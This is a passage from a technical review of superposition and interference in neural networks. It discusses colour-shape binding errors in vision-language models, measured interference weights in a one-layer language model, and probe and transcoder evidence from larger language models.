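A vision-language model, which processes both images and text, may report a green circle when shown a red circle and a green square. Unlike attacks on classifiers, this error needs no altered input. The model wrongly combines colours and shapes that are each familiar. *Do VLMs Have Bad Eyes?* (Vaithinathan Aravindan, Jha and Kulkarni, 2025) attributes such errors to superposition. A competing explanation is that the model represents each colour and shape correctly but fails to link them to the right objects.

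In *Understanding the Limits of Vision Language Models* (2024), Campbell, Rane and colleagues tested GPT-4o and three other models. When the models had to find a green circle among red circles, they were always right, even with 50 distractors. When they had to find a green L among red Ls and green Ts, accuracy was about 90% with five objects and fell substantially as the number grew. The error rates are out of date, but the contrast shows that the number of objects alone does not explain the errors, which were common only when the target shared each of its features with other objects.

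### Shared neurons in CLIP

Vaithinathan Aravindan and colleagues studied CLIP ViT-L/14, a version of a model that OpenAI trained to match images with captions. Many vision-language models use CLIP's image encoder. The researchers generated 500 images, each containing one to five objects. The objects varied by 16 features: five shapes, six colours and five positions.

A neuron's affinity for a feature is that feature's share of all the features counted in the 30 images that activated the neuron most. Of 24,576 neurons, the 1,000 with the most uneven affinities were kept. One of these responded to circles, squares and the colour pink.

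They then scored how far two features *f* and *g* share neurons:

$$S(f,g) = \sum_n \frac{a_f^{(n)} + a_g^{(n)}}{\sum_j a_j^{(n)}}$$

Here $a_f^{(n)}$ is the affinity of neuron *n* for feature *f*. Vaithinathan Aravindan and colleagues compared *S* with the distance between the two features' average image embeddings (CLIP's output vectors), and with how often an embedding was closest to the wrong feature's average. Feature pairs with a higher *S* tended to have closer average embeddings and more errors. They call the correlation weak and show it in scatter plots, but don't give a coefficient or the scores of any named pair.

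The formula is flawed because each neuron's affinities add up to 1. The denominator is therefore always 1, and *S* is just the total affinity for *f* plus the total affinity for *g*. A made-up example with two neurons shows this for circles and squares. The last column adds up the products of the two affinities, which would be a better measure of sharing.

| Arrangement | Neuron 1: circle, square | Neuron 2: circle, square | *S* | Sum of products |
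|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate neurons | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Shared neurons | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5, 0.5 | 2 | 0.5 |

If the researchers used the formula as printed, *S* cannot distinguish shared neurons from separate ones. All 120 pair scores would also be computed from only 16 totals, so the points in the plots would not be independent.

Differences in how often features appear could then produce the correlation. If objects occupy different positions and all choices are equally likely, each position appears in about 60% of the images and each colour in about 40%. A more frequent feature tends to appear more often among a neuron's top images, which raises *S*. The average embedding of images containing it also tends to be closer to the average of all images, which reduces its distance from other features.

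A corrected score would still measure mixed neurons, not overlapping directions, and a correlation would not show that overlap causes the errors. The study's error measure also does not test whether the model assigns a colour to the right object.

### Rare combinations in CLIP's training data

The shapes were combined at random, so the study did not vary how rare a combination was. *Impact of Pretraining Word Co-occurrence on Compositional Generalization in Multimodal Models* (2025) did this for pairs of concepts, using word counts from CLIP's training captions. It measured rarity with pointwise mutual information:

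$$\mathrm{PMI}(x,y) = \log \frac{P(x,y)}{P(x)\,P(y)}$$

Pointwise mutual information (PMI) is zero when two words occur together as often as chance predicts and negative when they do so less often. On generated images of concept pairs, PMI correlated with CLIP's accuracy at 0.97. The gap in accuracy between the top and bottom 5% of PMI values was 14%.

So the rarity of a combination matters even when each concept is common. The concepts in a rare pair may interfere with each other, or those in a common pair may help each other, as "December" helped the network reconstruct "Christmas". Testing each object alone would distinguish these explanations, because interference should make accuracy on a rare pair lower than on its members alone.

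Performance can also be predictable on entirely new combinations. *Pretraining Frequency Predicts Compositional Generalization of CLIP on Real-World Tasks* (2025) selected images of objects that never appeared together in the training data, and predicted CLIP's performance on them from how often each object appeared in that data.

### The binding problem

Cognitive scientists use the term "binding problem" for the question of how a brain or network keeps track of which features belong to the same object. Suppose a network represents a scene by adding up the directions of its colours and shapes. A red circle and a green square give

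$$h = w_{\text{red}} + w_{\text{circle}} + w_{\text{green}} + w_{\text{square}}$$

If a model represents a scene by adding one direction for each colour and shape, a green circle and a red square give exactly the same vector as a red circle and a green square. This happens even if the four directions are at right angles. Each colour and shape can then be read out correctly without interference, but no decoder can recover which colour belongs to which shape.

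We can also describe this failure as interference if we treat each whole object as a feature. Let the direction for "green circle" be $(w_{\text{green}} + w_{\text{circle}})/\sqrt{2}$, and define the other objects similarly. If the colour and shape directions are perpendicular and have length one, "green circle" has an overlap of 0.5 with both "red circle" and "green square". When those two objects are present, the readout for "green circle" is 0.5 + 0.5 = 1, the same as the readout for each of them. In the pentagon, A and C produced a false reading of B in a similar way.

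But here the overlap comes from shared colours and shapes, not from a shortage of dimensions, and it does not depend on how often red circles and green squares occur together. So evidence of interference between objects is not enough to support the claim about rare combinations.

Haputhanthri, Campbell and colleagues (2026), in *Binding Visual Features Point by Point*, found signs of such a code in Qwen2.5-VL-7B. The similarities between the model's representations of single coloured letters had a correlation of 0.93 with the pattern expected if letters share colour and shape components, and 0.63 with the pattern expected if every combination has its own representation. In a search task, the model's attention went mainly to distractors that shared a feature with the target.

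### Where the pairing is lost

CLIP often fails to choose between a correct caption and one with the colours swapped, but its image embeddings can still contain information about which colour belongs to which object. Koishigarina, Uselis and Oh (2025), in *CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally*, trained linear probes to read the colour of a named object in scenes with two objects. On colour-object pairs absent from the probes' training data, accuracy was 96%, compared with 12% for guessing. Probes on an encoder trained only to recognise which attributes were present reached 66%.

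Training one matrix to transform the text embeddings, while leaving both encoders unchanged, raised accuracy at choosing the right caption from 58% to 95%. The gains were smaller on more realistic benchmarks, for example from 62% to 74% on a test with swapped words.

The matrix did not change the image encoder's neurons or its output, so mixed neurons in the encoder cannot have destroyed the information needed for the two-object scenes. Interference could still have affected the original comparison, because a caption's embedding acts as a readout direction for the image embedding, and changing a readout direction can reduce interference.

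Crowded scenes are harder. As Koishigarina and colleagues added objects, the accuracy of the image probes fell from about 90% to 60%. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Formalizing the Binding Problem*, measured what remains in images with 18 coloured shapes. Let *O* be the list of objects present, *F* the list of colours and shapes present, and *Z* the network's representation. They calculate

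$$\beta = \frac{I(O; Z \mid F)}{H(O \mid F)}$$

The denominator is the uncertainty about the objects that remains once the colours and shapes are known. The numerator is the part of that uncertainty that *Z* removes.

In DINOv2-Large, an image model, the vector that summarises the whole image removed 42.4% of this uncertainty, while the full set of image-patch vectors removed 94.1%. Yet the best probe of the summary vector detected individual colours and shapes well, making 91% fewer errors than a constant guess. This pattern is expected from a binding failure, in which the vector keeps the features but loses much of the information about how they are paired.

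Experiments that change a model's activations give more direct evidence than probes do about what information the model uses. Assouel, Campbell and Webb (2025), in *Visual symbolic mechanisms*, found that Qwen2-VL-7B first locates the object it is about to describe, then uses that location to retrieve the object's colour and shape. Swapping the location signals of two objects made the model retrieve the other object's colour, with a success score of 93% to 99%.

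The researchers then asked the model to describe the missing object in an incomplete caption. Some images had many different colours and shapes, while others reused a few. The location signal was weaker when objects shared features. In one condition, the researchers replaced the model's activation at one layer with the average activation from images with many features and the same target location.

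| Grid | Accuracy, many features | Accuracy, few features | Few features, activation replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 × 3 | 0.99 | 0.89 | 0.94 |
| 4 × 4 | 0.79 | 0.59 | 0.70 |

The replacement recovered about half of the lost accuracy, so the location signal affects these errors. But because it also supplied the correct location, the improvement does not explain why the signal was weak. Assouel and colleagues leave that question open, and superposition could still be part of the answer.

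### Separating binding errors from superposition

Models were more accurate on the 3 × 3 images with nine colours and nine shapes than on those with three of each. This is evidence against a simple superposition account. If colours and shapes interfered because there were too few dimensions, 18 active features should usually cause more interference than six. Campbell and colleagues also found that models counted objects most accurately when every object had a different colour and shape. This comparison is not decisive, because reusing a feature could strengthen its signal and so increase its interference with others.

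More specific tests would compare the following observations.

| Test | If binding fails | If colour and shape directions interfere |
|---|---|---|
| One object with a rare combination | No swap with another object is possible | Errors can occur |
| Wrong features in a scene with several objects | They come from other objects in the scene | They may be absent from the scene |
| Scenes matched for object count and shared features | Error rate does not depend on overlap | Error rate rises with harmful overlap |

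The single-object test is the cleanest. It should use arbitrary coloured shapes, since a model might label a blue banana yellow because bananas are usually yellow.

Some benchmarks leave out errors that could help separate the explanations. *What Does Hard-Negative Fine-Tuning Teach Multimodal Large Language Models?* (2026) distinguishes assigning an attribute to the wrong object from reporting an object that is absent. Its benchmark contains only questions about objects that are present, which suits a study of binding. A test for interference should also include questions about absent objects, because a false feature readout could make a model report one.

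Training a model to handle objects one at a time does not distinguish between the explanations either. Haputhanthri and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B on scenes of 50 coloured letters to give each object's coordinates, colour and shape before answering. The targets were six colour-letter combinations in training and ten others in testing. This model stayed accurate when a scene contained several copies of the target, but a version trained to answer directly did not. Working through objects in sequence helps keep their features apart, but it may also reduce how many features interfere at once.

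### Orthogonal directions and new combinations

Uselis, Dittadi and Oh prove that, under strict conditions, a model can recognise new combinations of colour and shape only if its colour and shape directions are at right angles (*Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models*, 2026). Their theorem covers linear classifiers trained by gradient descent on concepts with two values each, such as red or green. The theorem assumes that the classifiers are right about every combination and give the same probabilities whichever permitted set of examples they were trained on. Each embedding must then be a sum of one vector per concept, and the change from green to red must be at right angles to the change from circle to square.

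In a small example of why overlap matters, a green circle is at zero, a red circle at *u*, a green square at *v* and a red square at *u* + *v*, where *u* and *v* have length one. A classifier trained on three of these objects learns the colour boundary with the widest margin. In the cases below, it projects each object onto *u* and labels it "red" if the result is above the boundary.

| Overlap of *u* and *v* | Held-out object | Boundary | Readout | Answer |
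|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.6 | Red square | 0.5 | 0.4 | Green |
| 0 | Red square | 0.5 | 1 | Red |
| 0.6 | Red circle | 1.1 | 1 | Green |

Large overlap of either sign can therefore cause an error on a new combination. Overlap between −0.5 and 0.5 never changes the answer in this example, so correct answers alone do not require exact right angles. Such overlap can still change the classifier's confidence, which the theorem does not allow.

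Uselis and colleagues also examined pretrained models from the CLIP, SigLIP and DINO families. They trained linear probes on 10% of the possible combinations in three image datasets and tested them on another, unseen 10%. A sum of one vector per concept value explained about 40% to 60% of the variation in the embeddings, after adjusting for the dominant directions. Models in which this sum explained more of the variation were more accurate on the unseen combinations. The average cosine similarity between directions for different concepts was about 0.09 to 0.12, compared with 0.32 in an untrained network.

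The trained models' directions were closer to right angles, but the accuracy result relates accuracy to how well the embeddings fit a sum, not to how much the directions overlap. One of the datasets, dSprites, shows a single shape in each image, so errors on it cannot come from swapping features between objects. Uselis and colleagues compared whole models, but comparing the error rate of each unseen dSprites combination with the overlap of its directions would test for interference without binding errors.

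## A one-layer language model with measured interference weights

Overlap between feature directions distorts the readout of features within a layer and also affects the connections between layers. When feature directions overlap in two layers, a weight matrix that connects one feature in the first to one in the second also connects features that overlap with those two.

### How overlap creates unintended connections

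Let $u_j$ be the feature directions in the first layer and $v_i$ those in the second, all of length one. Suppose each unit of feature *j* should add $c_{ij}$ to feature *i*. A matrix that stores these connections is

$$W = \sum_{i,j} c_{ij} \, v_i u_j^\top$$

The effect of feature *l* in the first layer on the readout of feature *k* in the second is then

$$v_k^\top W u_l = \sum_{i,j} c_{ij} \, (v_k \cdot v_i)(u_j \cdot u_l)$$

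The sum contains the intended connection $c_{kl}$, but every other connection also contributes, in proportion to the product of two overlaps. Suppose the only intended connection runs from "France" to "Paris", with strength 1. "France" has an overlap of 0.6 with "violin" in the first layer, and "Paris" has an overlap of 0.5 with "volcano" in the second. The matrix also connects "violin" to "Paris" at 0.6, "France" to "volcano" at 0.5, and "violin" to "volcano" at 0.3.

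Anthropic's *Circuits Updates — May 2023* introduced this idea as weight superposition in a short preliminary note. The note adds that such contributions can also help. If the network should also connect "violin" to "volcano", the 0.3 supplies part of that connection.

In a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, each layer adds its output to a running vector called the residual stream, and later layers read from it. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) multiplied the output weights of one layer by the input weights of a later one and called the products virtual weights. A virtual weight gives the direct effect of one component on another, even when many layers separate them. The same multiplication gives the direct effect of a single feature or token. An interference weight is a virtual weight that exists because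 directions overlap and is useless or harmful to the model's predictions.

One-layer models can also have unintended connections for another reason. An attention head copies information from earlier tokens to the current one. If a single head raises the probability of "mind" after "keep … in" and of "bay" after "keep … at", it must also raise the probability of "bay" after "keep … in". The head computes one factor from "keep" and the current token and another from "keep" and the next token, so it cannot treat each combination of the three tokens separately. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues often saw such "bugs" but did not measure how much they worsened the model's predictions.

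### Removing one weight from a toy network

Olah and colleagues measured the harm done by individual weights in a simpler toy model than the one with two sets of features that were never active together. This model was a ReLU autoencoder with 100 features and 20 dimensions, and each feature was active on 2% of inputs. Each feature should affect only its own output, so the matrix $W^\top W$ has 100 intended weights, on its diagonal, and 9,900 others. All 10,000 depend on the 2,000 numbers in *W*, so training cannot set each one separately.

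A weight was tested by setting its entry in $W^\top W$ to zero, leaving the other entries unchanged and recalculating the loss. The weight is useful if the loss rises, and interference if the loss falls or stays the same.

The opposite pair from the earlier toy examples illustrates this test. Each feature has a weight of 1 to its own output and −1 to the other's. Removing a feature's own weight raises the expected squared error by $p(1-p)$, because the network then misses the feature when it is active alone. Removing one of the −1 weights lowers the error by $p^2$, because it corrects one of the two outputs when both features are active. At $p = 0.01$, the changes are 0.0099 and 0.0001, so each −1 weight appears almost harmless on average.

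Olah and colleagues also considered defining interference as the difference between the actual weights and the ideal ones. This definition can disagree with the removal test. If the ideal weight is 1 and the actual weight is 0.8, the difference of −0.2 is interference, but by the removal test the whole weight is useful.

A second network, trained from a different random start, had unrelated interference weights, but the intended weights were clearly positive in both networks. Size alone would be a reasonable guide to which weights are intended in such a network. A harder toy model had 128 features in 16 dimensions and randomly chosen connections between inputs and outputs. Its intended and interference weights overlapped in size, so discarding the small ones would not separate them.

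### From 2.9 million parameters to 331 million virtual weights

In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) applied the removal test to a one-layer transformer trained on English text and code. The model has a 256-dimensional residual stream and a vocabulary of 4,096 tokens.

The model first looks up the current token's embedding, a vector of 256 numbers. It scores each possible next token by taking the inner product of the final residual stream and that token's unembedding vector. A function called softmax converts these 4,096 scores, called logits, into probabilities. The direct weight from one token to another is therefore the inner product of the first token's embedding and the second token's unembedding vector. There are about 16.8 million of these weights, but the two sets of vectors contain only about 2.1 million numbers.

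Two other paths contribute to the logits, one through four attention heads and the other through an MLP, a block of 1,024 neurons. Since single neurons often respond to several features, Turner and colleagues replaced the MLP with a transcoder that has 4,096 features. A transcoder is similar to a sparse autoencoder, but it predicts the MLP's output from the MLP's input. They added the transcoder's error back as a separate term so that the expanded model gave the same outputs as the original.

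Multiplying out every path gives the following virtual weights. A source can be any of the 4,096 tokens or any of 1,024 positions in the text.

| Connection | Virtual weights |
|---|---|
| Token or position directly to logit | 21.0 million |
| Token or position through attention to logit | 83.9 million |
| Transcoder feature to logit | 16.8 million |
| Token or position directly to transcoder feature | 21.0 million |
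| Token or position through attention to transcoder feature | 83.9 million |
| Pairs of tokens or positions that set the strength of attention | 104.9 million |

There are about 331 million virtual weights, compared with 2.9 million parameters in the original model. No change to those parameters would remove just one virtual weight, because each parameter contributes to many of them.

### Effectiveness and helpfulness

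The model's loss on one token is $-\ln p$, where *p* is the probability it gave to the correct next token. Loss is measured in nats, and each additional nat divides that probability by *e*, about 2.72. Guessing uniformly among 4,096 tokens gives a loss of 8.32 nats. The trained model's average loss on new text was 3.38 nats, equivalent to giving the correct token a probability of about 3.4% every time. Increases of 0.01 and 0.1 nats lower this typical probability by about 1% and 10%, in relative terms.

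A weight's effectiveness is the size of its effect on the output probabilities, whether good or bad. Turner and colleagues estimate how far the probabilities would move without the weight, using a standard measure of the difference between two distributions, the KL divergence. For a weight *w* that feeds the logit of token *j*, the estimate is

$$\text{effectiveness} = \tfrac{1}{2} \, w^2 \; \mathbb{E}\left[s^2 \, p_j (1 - p_j)\right]$$

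Here *s* is the activity of the source, which is 1 when the source token is present and 0 otherwise, and $p_j$ is the whole model's probability for token *j*. The factor $p_j(1-p_j)$ is close to zero when $p_j$ is close to zero. For example, a weight of 2 towards a token at probability 0.0001 has an effectiveness of about 0.0002 nats each time its source is present. A weight of 0.5 towards a token at probability 0.3 has an effectiveness of about 0.026 nats, which is 130 times as much, although the weight is a quarter of the size.

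The expectation does not depend on *w*, so a single pass over the text is enough to compute it for every pair of source and logit. For a weight that feeds a transcoder feature, Turner and colleagues first calculated how the feature's activity would change, including whether it would switch on or off, and then how that would shift the outputs. They estimated the effectiveness of all 331 million weights on about 537 million tokens.

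Helpfulness is the average change in loss after removing the weight, so it is positive when the weight improves predictions. For a weight that feeds a logit, it has an exact formula:

$$\text{helpfulness} = \mathbb{E}\left[\ln\left(1 - p_j(1 - e^{-sw})\right) + sw \, \mathbf{1}_{j=t}\right]$$

The symbol $\mathbf{1}_{j=t}$ equals 1 when *j* is the correct next token and 0 otherwise. If token *j* is never correct when the source is present, the last term is zero. The first term is negative for any positive weight, so in that case a positive weight must be harmful on that text, though the amount of harm is uncertain.

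Helpfulness takes a lot of compute to calculate for the other connections. A single weight usually helps on some tokens and hurts on others, so determining even the sign of its average helpfulness requires a lot of data. Turner and colleagues therefore measured random samples of weights on a billion tokens, with a 95% confidence interval for each.

### The weight from "IN" to "utions"

The main example is "ACETYLCHOLINE", the name of a neurotransmitter, which appears in capitals in some academic paper titles. After "IN", the correct next token is "E", but each path contributes most to some other token.

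| Path | Token with the largest contribution |
|---|---|
| Direct, from the current token and its position | " Mrs" |
| Attention | "ely" |
| MLP | "ATION" |

"E" is the one continuation that all three paths score fairly highly, so it does well when the model adds their contributions together.

The largest direct weight from the token "IN" raises the logit of "utions", the end of words such as "institutions". This token never follows "IN" in the model's training set. By the formula above, the weight can only make predictions worse on that set, and Turner and colleagues found that it was harmful. But the other paths lower the probability of "utions" so much that the weight has little effect. Its effectiveness is about a thousandth of that of the most effective weights from "IN".

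Ranking the weights by effectiveness instead of size moves "utions" down and leaves capitalised continuations at the top, with "T" first and "E" second. The direct contribution to "E" is smaller than the one to "utions", but it changes the probability of a token that is already plausible under the model.

This is good evidence that a large connection in a trained language model can worsen its predictions. Tokens and logits are known in advance, so the result does not depend on whether a dictionary found the right features. However, the connection only raises the loss slightly and does not make the model predict the wrong word.

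The evidence that overlap caused the weight is less direct. Turner and colleagues argue that there would be no reason for it to be large if training could set each virtual weight separately. That is plausible, since raising the probability of a token that never follows would not reduce the model's loss. But they do not identify which overlap produced the weight. The embedding of "IN" might, for instance, overlap with the embeddings of tokens that often precede "utions". Training a copy of the model with a separate number for every direct weight would test their argument.

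Training also covered only about 98 million tokens, once each, and the loss was still falling at the end. Longer training might have reduced this weight or produced others.

### Helpful and harmful weights across the model

The size of a virtual weight gives some indication of how helpful it is, but not a reliable one. For a feature that responds to Chinese text, the largest weights are helpful and favour a Chinese full stop and the bytes that begin Chinese characters. For a feature that responds to word endings in French and other European languages, however, the largest weights favour Arabic-script tokens, and Turner and colleagues found those weights ineffective and harmful.

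Effectiveness is a better guide, particularly at the extremes. In a sample of 1,111 weights from all six kinds of connection, the least effective weights had almost no effect on the loss, and those in the middle range were a mix of helpful and harmful. The most effective were all helpful, and for each kind of connection the most effective helpful weight was at least ten times as effective as any harmful one. This pattern would be expected, because training strongly corrects a harmful weight that often changes the output but barely corrects one that seldom does.

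A larger random sample of 7,765 weights gives a rough idea of the total harm. About 48% had positive average helpfulness and about 40% had negative, although many of these averages were too close to zero for their sign to be certain. The positive averages added up to about 13 times as much as the negative ones. Scaling the sample up to all 331 million weights would give about six nats of help and half a nat of harm. These totals are only rough estimates, because the effect of removing many weights together is not the sum of their separate effects, and measurement errors inflate both totals.

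Turner and colleagues also removed weights in bulk, starting with the least effective, and measured the loss on text not used in training.

| Share of virtual weights removed | Increase in loss, in nats |
|---|---|
| 45% | 0.00015 |
| 70% | 0.011 |
| 85% | 0.070 |

Removing the smallest weights first hurt performance more at every stage than using the effectiveness ranking. Even with that ranking, performance was much worse when only 1% of the weights remained, which is roughly as many weights as the original model has parameters.

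The table shows that most virtual weights have little effect on average predictions. Some of the removed weights may not have been interference, however, because the ranking does not distinguish good effects from bad ones. About 50 million weights remain after 85% are removed. Turner and colleagues doubt that a better ranking would leave far fewer, and think it is more promising to describe the model in terms of other components, such as parts of speech.

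Earlier work found many unused connections in a larger model and suggested interference as a possible cause. The one-layer study also measures the harm but, like the earlier work, does not connect it to rare combinations of features. The weight from "IN" to "utions" acts at full strength whenever "IN" is the current token, whether or not a second feature is present.

### When the cancelling contributions are missing

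A rare combination could make such a weight more harmful, although Turner and colleagues did not test this hypothesis. The weight does little harm as long as other contributions, which depend on the rest of the text, keep the probability of "utions" low. If "IN" appeared in a context that lacked those contributions, or that raised the probability of "utions" for some other reason, the same weight would have a much larger effect.

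Suppose a weight of 2 favours an incorrect token. The table shows the weight's effect for three different probabilities that the rest of the model might give that token.

| Probability without the weight | Probability with the weight | Loss added by the weight, in nats |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 0.0007 | 0.0006 |
| 0.01 | 0.07 | 0.06 |
| 0.1 | 0.45 | 0.49 |

In the first row, the incorrect token is already very unlikely, so the weight is practically harmless. In the last row, the weight makes that token the likely prediction. The weight is the same in each row, and only the contributions from other paths differ.

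Large contributions from different paths can cancel each other in this model. One feature responds to line breaks in lists of declarations in computer code, and its largest positive direct weights come from positions in the text. Position also affects the feature through attention. In 271 sample texts, the two effects changed in opposite directions by almost equal amounts, so their sum stayed roughly constant. A researcher who read only the direct weights would wrongly conclude that the feature depends on where a token appears.

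This cancellation held across ordinary texts, so the example is not a failure. The hypothesis requires some combination of tokens or features that removes a cancelling contribution, keeps the harmful weight active, and leaves the incorrect token with enough probability for the weight to matter. A rare combination might equally well lower that probability further and make the weight even less harmful.

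Average helpfulness would not distinguish these possibilities. If the last row of the table applied to one in a million uses of "IN" and the first row applied to the rest, the rare cases would add about 0.0000005 nats to an average harm of 0.0006 per use. The removal experiments have the same limitation, because a weight could rank among the least effective 70% and still determine the prediction on a combination that hardly ever occurs in the text used to rank it.

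## Large language models studied with probes and sparse autoencoders

For superposition interference to cause a large language model's errors on rare feature combinations, the model's features must overlap, the overlap must change what later layers read, and those changes must cause wrong outputs. In large models, researchers have good evidence of the overlap, some evidence of its effect on later layers, and very little evidence that this effect causes wrong outputs. The probes, sparse autoencoders and transcoders they use to estimate a large model's features also make errors that can look like interference.

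### Phrases spread over shared neurons

In 2023, Gurnee and colleagues carried out one of the first searches for superposition in full language models, studying seven Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They used sparse probes, which are linear probes limited to a small number *k* of neurons. If a probe works with *k* = 1, a single neuron is enough to detect a property of the input, but if it needs several neurons, the model may have spread the property over them.

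Researchers used probes to look for neurons that distinguish a two-word phrase from text containing only one of its words. They tested 21 phrases, such as "social security", whose meaning differs from that of the separate words. For every phrase, many single neurons made this distinction almost perfectly. On a much wider range of text, however, the same neurons also responded to many unrelated phrases. One neuron in the smallest model responded to "prime factors", but across 10 billion tokens of text, 16 of the 20 examples that activated it most were German words beginning with "Schönhe".

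Several such neurons together can still identify a phrase. Gurnee and colleagues found three neurons in one layer that all responded to "social security". Other text often activated an individual neuron more strongly than "social security" did, but the sum of the three activations separated the phrase almost perfectly from every other token combination in the data.

Suppose, for example, that "social security" gives each of the three neurons an activity of 1, while any other phrase activates only one of them, with an activity of up to 2. The sum is 3 for "social security" and at most 2 for any other phrase, so a threshold of 2.5 always gives the right answer. Two other phrases active at once could raise the sum to 4 and cause a false detection, but this never happens because a token can complete only one two-word phrase.

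Mutually exclusive features therefore suit superposition well. Gurnee and colleagues add that a neuron can easily detect a phrase sharply, because it needs to combine only the current token with the previous one. Detecting that a text is in French depends instead on many small pieces of evidence, so weak evidence for French is harder to distinguish from interference.

Phrases are good evidence of shared neurons, but they are poorly suited to testing for failures on rare combinations because two phrases cannot end at the same token, which leaves no joint input to test. Attention could later bring information about both phrases to one position, where they might interfere, but the experiment did not cover this.

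Shared neurons also do not prove that feature directions overlap, since perpendicular directions can also share neurons if they are rotated relative to the neurons. To address this, Gurnee and colleagues showed that single neurons detected the phrases better than random combinations of neurons did, which would be unlikely if the model had placed its features without regard to neurons. They also argue that there must be more features than neurons, because GPT-3 has five million neurons and probably knows about more people than that. The number of people is a plausible estimate rather than a count.

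### Removing a neuron

Gurnee and colleagues also measured how the loss changed when they fixed a context neuron's activity at zero. Context neurons respond to a general property of a text, such as its language, and the ones tested appeared to represent only that property. Removing one neuron for French raised the loss on French text by 8% in the smallest model, which has about 12,000 neurons, but by only 0.2% in the largest, which has about 524,000. The loss on other text barely changed.

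These results show that the models use the neurons and that a larger model depends less on any one of them. The results do not measure interference, and removing a phrase neuron would not isolate it, because that would remove the neuron's useful contribution along with any false signal.

Even the context neurons may respond to a second, unnoticed feature. Gurnee and colleagues warn that random samples of text will probably miss a very rare one. One neuron scored above 0.95 out of 1 as a detector of scientific paper titles, but paper titles accounted for fewer than half of its activations, and the rest came from section titles. The score was high because section titles were so rare among the examples without a paper title. A probe's average score is most likely to hide features this rare, which are also the most relevant to the claim.

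### Connections between features that never occur together

In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) studied the connections between features. They trained cross-layer transcoders, which predict the outputs of all a model's MLP layers from sparsely active features. Each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and every later one. The largest transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million features, and the largest for an 18-layer research model had 10 million.

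The virtual weight from a feature *i* to a later feature *j* is an inner product:

$$V_{ij} = \left(\sum_{\ell} d_i^{\,\ell}\right) \cdot e_j$$

Here $d_i^{\,\ell}$ is the direction that feature *i* writes at layer *ℓ*, $e_j$ is the direction that feature *j* reads, and the sum covers the layers between them. Millions of features share one residual stream, so almost every pair has some connection. For a feature that makes the research model name a game, many of the strongest connections led to features with no clear relation to games.

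To find out how common this was, Ameisen and colleagues took 1,000 features and checked whether each connected pair was ever active together on about 150 million tokens. Most very small weights joined pairs that were never active together. More surprisingly, a significant proportion of the largest positive weights, including those in the top millionth, also joined such pairs. Ameisen and colleagues say this suggests interference but does not prove it, because a larger sample might contain tokens on which the model uses these connections.

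According to the appendix that reports these counts, they come from the 18-layer model. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* later attributed the counts to Claude 3.5 Haiku and acknowledged that the earlier work had called the weights interference "without further evidence". The small model is therefore better evidence that such weights do harm, because researchers measured a harmful weight's effect on the loss there.

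The unused connections are still evidence about internal readouts. Whenever a source feature was active in the sample, a large positive weight changed the readout by raising the input to the target feature. The target never became active at those times, so its other inputs must have kept it below its threshold. A rare combination could supply the missing input and switch the target on by mistake, but Ameisen and colleagues did not test this. Large negative weights are harder to interpret, because they may be why the two features are never active together.

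### Weighting connections by co-activation

Ameisen and colleagues tried to remove interference by taking co-activation into account. They multiplied each virtual weight by a statistic of the two features' activities, $a_i$ for the source and $a_j$ for the target:

$$\text{weighted value} = \frac{\mathbb{E}[a_i a_j]}{\mathbb{E}[a_j]} \, V_{ij}$$

For on-off features, the fraction is the share of the target's active tokens on which the source is also active. The following made-up example compares two sources for one target.

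| Source | Virtual weight | Share of the target's active tokens | Weighted value | Contribution when active |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare partner | 2 | 0.001% | 0.00002 | 2 |
| Common partner | 0.05 | 50% | 0.025 | 0.05 |

The common partner ranks far above the rare one, although it contributes one-fortieth as much when both sources are active. For the feature that names games, many more of the top connections were interpretable under this ranking. It kept links to a similar feature and to one for Ultimate frisbee, and removed many unrelated links.

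Ameisen and colleagues point out two flaws in the method. Some tiny virtual weights rank at the top because their features are so often active together, which suggests that the method does more than remove interference. It also handles inhibition badly, because a feature that always switches another off is never active with it.

The weighting is a problem for studying rare combinations because a pair of features that was never active together gets a value of zero, however large its virtual weight. The method is useful for describing how a model handles ordinary text, but a search for failures should start with the large weights it discards.

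### Overlap and loss in wider models

Overlap might also contribute to a language model's ordinary errors. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* tested this by comparing models of different widths. In its toy model, 1,000 features shared a space of 10 to 100 dimensions, with an average of one feature active per input. When the network represented most of its features and those features were about equally common, the average squared overlap and the loss both fell in proportion to $1/m$, where *m* is the width.

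For directions spread evenly through *m* dimensions, the average squared overlap is about $1/m$. An active feature increases the squared error of every other feature's readout by roughly the squared overlap between their directions, so the loss also falls roughly as $1/m$.

The paper then examined four families of open language models, OPT, GPT-2, Qwen and Pythia, with about 100 million to 70 billion parameters. It treated each token as a feature and took the token's unembedding vector as its direction. The average squared overlap again fell roughly as $1/m$. The loss fitted the formula

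$$L = \frac{C}{m^{\alpha}} + L_0, \qquad \alpha = 0.91 \pm 0.04$$

The constant $L_0$ is the part of the loss that does not depend on model size, such as loss from the unpredictability of language. Doubling the width removes about 47% of the loss above $L_0$.

This is good evidence that token directions overlap in large models. The evidence that overlap causes the loss is weaker, because wider models also have more layers and more parameters. According to the paper, losses from processing in the transformer layers could fall at a similar rate. A stronger test would vary the overlap while keeping model size fixed.

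The average also gives almost no information about particular pairs. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens has about 1.25 billion pairs, and in a model with 4,096 dimensions their expected average squared overlap is about 0.00024. Adding nearly 5,000 pairs with an overlap of −0.8 would raise that average by only 1%, which could easily go unnoticed in the comparison between widths.

Tokens are also an unusual choice of feature for studying joint activity, because only one token is the correct next token at each position. If the output directions of two tokens overlap, the model can confuse one with the other, which is alternating interference. Simultaneous interference between two properties of the text would have to occur elsewhere in the model.

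### Experiments closer to a direct test

The controlled test described earlier would compare a model's errors on rare pairs of strongly overlapping features with its errors on equally rare pairs that overlap little. No published experiment appears to make this comparison in a large language model.

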